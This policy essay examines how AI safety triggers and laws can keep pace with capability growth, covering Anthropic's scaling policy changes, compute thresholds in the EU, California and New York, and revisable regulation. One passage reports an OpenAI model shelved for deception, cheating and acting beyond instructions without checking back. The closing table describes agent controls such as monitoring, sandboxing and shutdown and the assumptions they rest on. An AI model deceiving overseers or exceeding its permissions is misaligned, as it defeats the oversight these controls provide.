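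Twelve months is a realistic lag for serious safeguards. Anthropic described the safeguards for its next safety level as under development in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025. Infrequent testing adds to the delay. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. That was reasonable at the time, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability can now triple between tests.

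The formula also helps decide when to switch a rule off. Models don't lose abilities when progress stalls, so a rule that lapses only when capability falls below the trigger level would probably never lapse. The regulator should instead recalculate the level using the latest doubling time. If the doubling time lengthened to 24 months, the level for a 12-month lag would rise to 113 hours, and the duties on a 27-hour model could fall back to reporting. Requiring the same result at two reviews in a row would keep one odd measurement from ending the rule.

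### False alarms and misses

Nobody can measure a 16-hour horizon exactly. Suppose a measurement is within a factor of 2.3 of the true value 95% of the time, roughly the error ErnestScribbler considered. A trigger set at 16 hours will then miss a model with a true horizon of 16 hours half the time, because the model will score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of these models, but also some that are still well short of 16 hours.

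| Line on the test | Chance of missing a true 16-hour model | Chance of a false alarm from a true 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 5% |
| 11 hours | about 20% | about 20% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 50% |

The right line depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the model has really crossed the line. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

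p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threshold crossing would do nine times as much damage as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the chance of a crossing reaches 10%. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes would do equal damage.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of models tested. If companies release ten models a year and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance of at least one that year. Requiring a second test would lengthen the lag, and it would reduce the risk only if the second test can go wrong in a different way from the first. Two runs on the same tasks share any error in the tasks. It may be better to require little at first, so that a single high reading starts preparations and only a confirmed one brings the full rule into force.

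### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic was the first AI company to test these ideas, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to move to a stricter level, with stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood later models better.

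Anthropic also promised to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The first version of Anthropic's policy built in lead time by requiring tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous ability. Within a year, Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't predict this confidently, and in October 2024 it dropped the requirement. The same revision replaced fixed tests with a requirement that the company argue that a model was still far from the threshold. It also downgraded one trigger, an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a "checkpoint" that called only for more testing and faster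 preparation.

Eleven other companies followed with similar frameworks, which helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The trigger worked in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These included classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't certain that the models had crossed the threshold, but it treated that uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards. It later said that the costs had been reasonable.

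In the same month, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the weapons threat came mainly from many users getting access without safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but a company that loosens a standard just as it takes effect will struggle to persuade outsiders that the standard binds it.

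### The February 2026 rewrite

The next threshold concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and its laboratory trials were slower than its model releases. Second, governments had done little, so it could not count on rules that applied to its competitors. Third, it could not meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. A RAND report it cited found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

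Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, moved stronger security into its recommendations for the industry, and dropped its promise to pause. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that explain why it thinks continuing is justified.

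Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy but came to see it more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would require very costly safeguards or a pause. It also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. This escape clause initially applied only in an "extreme emergency" but later became much broader. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and preferred that Anthropic be honest about that rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

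Williams and Freund still had serious objections. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing more in return. And if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, they think it should lobby harder for regulation.

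Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes critics who were much angrier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that the company had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, could recall almost no case of one keeping an expensive safety promise when the time came.

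Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that he and others had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. But he also saw some success in the failure, because companies had tested precise if-then rules voluntarily and learned how extremely hard it was to specify sensible thresholds years ahead. They learned this before any legislature had written bad thresholds into law.

Anthropic and its critics partly agree. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Their complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Whoever is right about the rewrite, a legislature should take that complaint seriously before relying on such promises instead of passing a law.

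Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without a threshold that could temporarily halt development, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Risk Reports partly address this, but a reader must notice the trend in them and persuade somebody to act.

The Roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found at least as many ways around its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can evidently motivate engineers, although Anthropic both set this one and judged the result.

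### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it confirmed that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, restricted unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them.

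The AI research threshold changed in both April and July. Anthropic now considers it met if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without AI's help. That rate must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly account for much of the difference. The threshold would not apply if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits it has found this threshold difficult to define.

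*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two nearly contradictory statements that Anthropic made in November about whether it had met the threshold. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met it, though the company was uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said that the company had met it, judging by its expected future models and overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research.

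In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already interpreted METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic was over the threshold. METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate could not settle this on its own, because it was very uncertain and fell almost exactly on the threshold.

Crossing the threshold obliged Anthropic to do surprisingly little. It had promised more security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It had promised to delay development only if it was clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level could show strong safety measures that it had yet to match. Neither condition would be met in a close race with less careful companies.

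Anthropic delayed training its next model even though, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, paused general release of new frontier models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

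The company made its most public slowdown after it had removed the promise to pause. Defenders of that change can reasonably say that good judgement worked where a rigid rule might have led to evasion. But the company can reverse a slowdown it chose to make, and in November it also became answerable to stock market investors.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

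This standard did stop a release, perhaps partly because of where it put the burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a company usually carries on until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, whereas a release standard keeps the model unreleased until it passes. An ambiguous result therefore delays the release, much as one led to extra safeguards in May 2025.

The decision was also easier because OpenAI had other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Cancelling the new one meant giving up a significant improvement, especially in work without human help, but customers still had a very recent product. Having to withdraw its only competitive model would be a much harder test for the company.

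OpenAI set this standard and ran the tests itself, and it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Outsiders cannot know how many other models nearly failed. A release standard also does not specify what a company may do with a model internally, although Jain said that OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too.

### Rules that tighten in steps

If a single threshold separates ordinary rules from a pause, people will dispute every measurement. Using several smaller steps lowers the stakes of each measurement and means a false alarm does less harm. Anthropic has promised concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning government policies that become stricter as risk rises.

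The industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy already resemble a set of such triggers. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should show that individuals and small teams still could not use it to cause a catastrophe. If it could help make new kinds of weapon, the developer should show the same for well-funded groups. Once AI can automate research, the developer should show this for the most capable states and for its own staff, including its chief executive.

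These steps specify what a developer must prove and leave the method open, so they should stay useful longer than a list of controls. But companies will disagree about what counts as proof. Anthropic accepts this and thinks third parties should decide which arguments are good enough. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the strictest duties.

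In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. He would also limit how quickly companies can use a new model to build its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, though The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

Such a waiting period can give other safeguards more time. Suppose every company adopted one, each 3.6-month doubling included one wait, and research stopped completely during it. A 14-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about 4.1 months and raise the trigger level for a 12-month lag from 16 hours to 21. A 90-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about 6.6 months and raise the trigger level to 45 hours. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models.

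This supports the complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that a 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself in earnest. Six such waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer, so it is probably more useful as a rehearsal than as protection.

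### What makes a trigger bind

The company that pays for the safeguards should not be the only one to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold for stricter rules. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to outside measurement than most earlier arrangements, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence. A law could let a company protect its trade secrets while giving the evaluator an unconditional right to publish whether it thinks the model has crossed the threshold.

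A rule also needs a default for unclear results, since most results near a threshold will be unclear. The simplest default is to apply the stricter duties whenever the threshold falls within the measurement's margin of error, until the developer produces better evidence. This gives developers a reason to improve their tests quickly, whereas they would have little reason to do so if unclear results kept them under the looser rules.

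The consequences must also be light enough that somebody will carry them out. Anthropic applied ASL-3 when the burden was reasonable and rewrote its policy before the levels that were too burdensome took effect. An extreme penalty gives everyone involved a reason to overlook that a model has crossed the threshold. Drafters should ask whether a company could comply while its competitors carried on as before. If it couldn't, they need a milder consequence or a law that binds the competitors too. For the most dangerous capabilities, a milder consequence may protect nobody, so voluntary triggers can't replace law there.

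Regulators can often recognize a bad trigger before it fires. One sign is that its definition keeps changing as models get close to meeting it, particularly if the company that must comply writes the changes. Some changes will be honest corrections, so a sensible rule would allow changes but apply them only to later models, unless an outside reviewer agrees to apply them sooner. Another sign is that nobody can say what would happen once the trigger fires. A regulator can check by asking a company which training run or release it would stop first, and who has the authority to stop it.

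## Writing laws whose scope and duties can be revised

A trigger in a company's safety policy applies only to that company's models. A legislature has to define whose models its triggers and duties will cover, and lawyers may argue about the wording for years. A bad definition does less damage if it can be corrected quickly, so drafters also need a workable way of changing it.

### Four ways to define scope

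Many laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. Legislators can instead base the cutoff on what a model cost to train, what it can do, or how much money its developer makes.

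California's SB 53 directs officials advising on these definitions to consider whether developers can determine before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan their training runs in advance, while capability does badly because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

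| Basis for scope | If progress is faster than expected | If progress is slower than expected | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Efficient models become dangerous below the line | Cheaper computing brings ordinary models over it | Yes |
| Training cost | Dangerous models become cheap | Bigger budgets bring in ordinary products | Roughly, if the law says which costs count |
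| Capability | Models pass every test, so the tests stop telling them apart | Firms keep paying to test for dangers that never arrived | No |
| Company revenue | Small firms build dangerous models | Large firms carry duties for harmless ones | Yes, from last year's accounts |

Adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold can reduce the burden on small firms, but it also gives developers another way to avoid duties. California's heaviest duties fall on developers that pass the compute threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A laboratory with billions in investment but nothing on sale has no revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models.

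Any sharp threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in Europe, for example, has an obvious reason to consider stopping at 9.9 × 10^24. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that developers redesign or split up their systems to fit legal categories without making them much safer, but offers no measurements.

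### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then have an equal two years later that took only

10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A law that starts at 10^25 would not cover the developer of the later model, even though that model is just as capable. In about 25 months, a model below the threshold would match even one that is at ten times the threshold today.

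The same threshold covers too many models if capability stalls while computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $20 million and the price falls 30% a year. The run would cost $3.4 million after five years and less than $600,000 after ten. Universities and mid-sized firms could then train such models routinely, and would face duties that legislators wrote for a handful of frontier companies. These rates are illustrative, but any steady fall in either quantity will eventually make a fixed threshold wrong.

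Whoever updates a law's compute threshold must first decide what it is for, because its purpose determines which way it should move. If the law targets a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it targets the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as companies train larger ones. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 operations should have fallen to 1.1 × 10^24 for the first purpose and risen to 1.6 × 10^26 for the second. These differ by a factor of 144, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

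California chose to have its law follow the frontier, and each year it reviews how to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". In the same law, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Raising the threshold would therefore keep the law to its stated purpose but would leave more of those models outside it.

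A law aimed at a fixed danger could instead lower its computation threshold automatically each year, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. Suppose the formula assumed that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, but it fell only twofold. After four years, the threshold would be about five times too low. A fixed threshold would in that case be 16 times too high. But if efficiency stopped improving, the formula would make the threshold 81 times too low after four years, and the law would cover many ordinary systems. A regulator should therefore be able to suspend the formula, and the law should set a minimum threshold.

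### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

The best-known example of a legal definition becoming outdated is in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was among the best available. According to Winter and Bullock, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

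That figure excludes the further training that turned the base model into R1. Because it covers only the final run, it also excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts and researchers' salaries. The company's total spending must have been much higher, but it would have had to be about 17 times the published figure to reach SB 1047's threshold, and a cost definition might not have counted salaries or experiments. A drafter who uses cost has to specify in advance which expenses count, or companies will count them in whichever way keeps them outside the law.

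Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency define frontier models, because an agency could have updated the cost threshold much faster than legislators could pass a new bill. They are probably right about the speed, but lowering the threshold from $100 million to $5 million would have covered many of the start-ups that the higher figure was probably meant to reassure. An earlier version of the bill left more of the definition to regulators and had no cost threshold. The failure therefore had as much to do with choosing cost as the measure as with writing the number into a statute.

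R1 showed that a leading product could be built on a cheap base model, which is enough to invalidate a definition meant to identify leading products. But it didn't show that a $6 million model could cause a catastrophe, so someone who cares only about catastrophes could reasonably have waited for evidence of that before changing the threshold.

### Who should be able to change the rules

Putting definitions in a statute gives firms certainty and keeps important decisions with elected politicians. Leaving definitions to an agency makes them easier to correct, but voters can't remove its officials. US constitutional law also limits how far Congress can delegate decisions of great economic and political significance to an agency. Winter and Bullock think limits on the agency's powers and oversight by elected politicians can partly address these problems. For example, a legislature could state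 the purpose of a compute threshold and let the agency move it anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Companies would know the range they had to plan for, and moving the threshold outside it would require a vote by the legislature.

The EU has an intermediate option called a delegated act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the change, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. This keeps politicians involved without requiring them to pass a new law. But the Commission can use delegated acts only for "non-essential elements", so it can often change a number or a list but not the concept behind it.

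Scheduled reviews are the mildest option, and legislators like them because they are easy to promise. A review can find that a rule is out of date, but somebody still has to change it. Each review also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby, and firms may delay investment until it ends. Holding reviews less often reduces that uncertainty but lets the rule fall further behind the technology. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a compute threshold will be outdated by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of 81 after four.

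An expiry date, or sunset clause, puts more pressure on legislators because the rule ends unless they renew it. This suits a strict rule adopted on weak evidence, but it suits protection against a serious danger much less well, since opponents can end the protection by preventing a vote. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that legislators will rethink the rule, as Congress showed when it kept extending its moratoriums on internet taxes and spaceflight rules.

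If nobody acts, the old rule continues under most laws and disappears under a sunset clause. A drafter could choose a default in between, such as a threshold that adjusts by formula or duties that fall back to basic reporting. The default should be something both sides somewhat dislike, because a side that prefers it has no reason to negotiate.

### Duties that leave the method open

Legislators can reduce the need for revision by setting a goal and letting companies decide how to meet it. Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral if it regulates uses and effects without depending on one technical design. The Audio Home Recording Act shows the danger of being more specific. It put duties on devices made mainly for digital music recording, so it did not cover personal computers, which soon made it obsolete.

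SB 53 uses the open approach for its main duty. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering topics such as dangerous capabilities, security and the internal use of models. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rule like this can make a company explain a change in public, but the company doesn't need anyone's permission to make it, so its promises bind it only until it changes them. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

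Open duties can also be too vague to follow. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that her state's frontier AI bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The usual remedy is to put the details in a technical standard or a code of practice, which experts can revise without amending the law. But writing standards takes time, and in Europe it took so long that legislators had to postpone the duties.

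*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, before most of the EU's AI rules applied. The experts largely agreed that regulation would stay useful depending more on how authorities implemented and enforced it than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second. Still, the EU's difficulties since then look much more like failures of implementation than of drafting.

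### The EU AI Act

The pacing problem affected the EU's AI Act while it was still being negotiated. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 with rules for particular uses of AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models before the final text appeared in 2024. The Act came into force that August, with different duties starting on different dates.

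Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" is classed as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model doesn't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

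This design is better than a compute threshold alone because it allows errors in both directions to be corrected. A company can argue that its large but ordinary model should be exempt, and regulators can extend the rules to a small but dangerous one. But both remedies require expert staff and work one model at a time. If the threshold is badly out of date, officials could spend most of their time on exceptions.

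In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission is legally required to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Once it adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. They can shorten the wait by saying early that they won't object. In principle, the EU could therefore change the threshold within a few months of deciding on a new one.

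In practice, updating the threshold has been slower. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal list of priorities in February 2026 included a review of the threshold but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

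A delay like this can be reasonable, because raising the threshold would free some developers from duties just as enforcement began, and lowering it would impose duties on many more. But postponing the criteria for systemic risk is odd, since regulators need them to judge dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### The Digital Omnibus

The threshold stayed the same, but the EU's full legislature changed other parts of the Act fairly quickly. The Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI used in hiring, would have begun.

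It moved the start of those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that some member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's note, the bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

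Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has delayed the law without fixing its excessive demands. That is a fair criticism of the new dates, but the Omnibus also made some substantive changes. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many products count as high-risk, and softened a duty to train staff. It also banned AI systems for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, in response to tools that had spread since the Act passed.

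The delay will have effects beyond 2027, because systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same model. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to bring exempt systems to market, although suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030. Frequent updates may still bring many AI products under the rules, but a developer could hold back an improvement to stay exempt. Anyone who postpones a rule should check whether the delay also exempts products sold in the meantime.

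The contrast with the compute threshold suggests that formal procedure isn't the main cause of delay. Parliament and the Council finished a complicated law in eight months because they faced a deadline. The Commission had an easier procedure but no deadline, and it left the threshold unchanged for at least a year after planning to update it. A drafter who wants a threshold to stay current should probably focus less on simplifying the procedure than on setting a date by which officials must either change the threshold or publish their reasons for keeping it.

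The Act schedules regular reviews, but the yearly ones don't cover the compute threshold. *Article 112* requires a yearly review of the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. Broader reviews start in 2028 and 2029 and then recur every four years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 10,000-fold in the four years between reviews. Even at the older seven-month rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold.

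The code of practice for general-purpose models is the most adaptable part of the EU system because it binds companies relatively weakly. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create the legal presumption that following a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal implementing act, partly because they have limited legal effect.

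### California and New York

California's first yearly review of the definitions in SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of them: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and align its recommendations with federal definitions where that fits the law's purpose.

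The department sends its advice to the legislature and can't change the definitions itself. Legislators have no duty to reply. To adopt a recommendation, they must pass a bill, and ordinary California bills take effect the following January. A change the department proposed at the end of 2026 would therefore probably not apply until 2028. At the illustrative threefold rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds in the meantime.

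California's definition anticipates one kind of change. It counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the definition by moving work to a later stage. It excludes computation used to generate the model's answers, which would be hard to count in advance because it depends on how customers use the model.

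New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The office can therefore clarify duties or add detail to them without a new statute, but changing a figure set in the statute itself would normally take a bill.

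New York revised the RAISE Act before it applied to anyone. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. A senator introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed them eleven weeks later, on 27 March, which shows how fast a legislature can move once the bargaining is over. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on $500 million in yearly revenue. They also brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. That makes compliance easier for companies, but if $500 million turns out to be a poor threshold, both states will have the same gap.

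| What might need changing | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time plus up to three months, or six with an extension |
| EU bans and start dates | Parliament and the Council | About eight months for the Omnibus |
| California's definitions | The legislature, after yearly advice | Usually the January after a bill passes |
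| A developer's own framework in California | The developer | At once, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's detailed rules | The new office | As long as a rulemaking takes |
| New York's revenue line | The legislature | Eleven weeks in 2026, after the main deal |

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt both state laws, meaning it can override them with federal law, and their drafters can't control whether it does. It considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but didn't pass one. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as aimed at limiting state regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York has gone ahead with the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports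 that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026, and that the new office had already opened registration for developers.

Both states have prepared for federal rules on reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal version is about as strict or stricter. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rules later become too weak. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A clause like this spares companies duplicate paperwork and restores the state's rules if the federal government drops its own.

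Broad pre-emption would make AI law harder to revise if Congress replaced the states' rules with fixed definitions. Congress passes few laws, so an outdated federal threshold might last for years, and no state could correct it. Supporters of pre-emption are right that 50 different definitions would be costly. A federal law could set common definitions and still allow revision by giving a federal agency power to update them, or by letting the states legislate again if Congress or the agency missed a review.

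### Laws that are revisable only on paper

The easiest check is whether anyone has used the power to revise. A regulator that has never changed a threshold may have had no reason to, but it should be able to show when it last considered a change and why it decided against one. This is hard to enforce if the law uses a phrase such as "when necessary", which sets no clear deadline.

Who has to respond to a review also matters. If legislators can ignore the new definition an agency recommends each year, the review may do little more than document how outdated the law has become. Requiring legislators to vote on the recommendation, or at least to publish an answer within 90 days, would add almost no work.

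Broad rulemaking power is of little use if an agency lacks the staff to write rules. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office may well grow quickly, but if it has only a few employees, it will probably spend its first years registering companies and reading incident reports.

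Some laws let officials change a threshold but not the category it applies to. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's rules apply to models, and that the regulator can't switch to regulating the companies that make them. It is often already unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own duties. If developers move to continuously updated systems, changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold won't settle that question. Drafters can look for this weakness by asking officials to write the amendment they would need if "model" stopped being a useful category, and then asking who would have the power to adopt it.

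## Making controls on today's agents extend to more capable ones

Software and office procedures, rather than laws, impose most of the day-to-day limits on AI agents. The companies that run agents decide which files an agent can open, who approves its actions and who reads the records, usually with their current agents in mind. A control is extensible if a company can adapt it to more capable agents by changing settings or adding parts, without rewriting it. This depends largely on what the control's designers assumed about the agents and the people supervising them.

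| Control | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person accepts or rejects an action before the agent takes it | People can keep up with the agent and judge its work |
| Limited permissions | The agent can use only certain files, tools and accounts | The owner knows what the agent could do with them |
| Identity | Each agent has its own credentials, and a named person answers for it | The agent acts alone, for one person |
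| Logging | Software records each action | Somebody will read the record in time |
| Monitoring | People or software watch for unusual behaviour | Harmful behaviour looks unusual, and the watcher is fast enough |
| Isolated test environment | The agent works on copies, away from real systems | The isolation holds, the tasks are short enough to test, and the agent doesn't notice that it is in a test |
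| Shutdown | An operator stops the agent | Tasks are short, so little has happened yet, and the work stops when the agent does |

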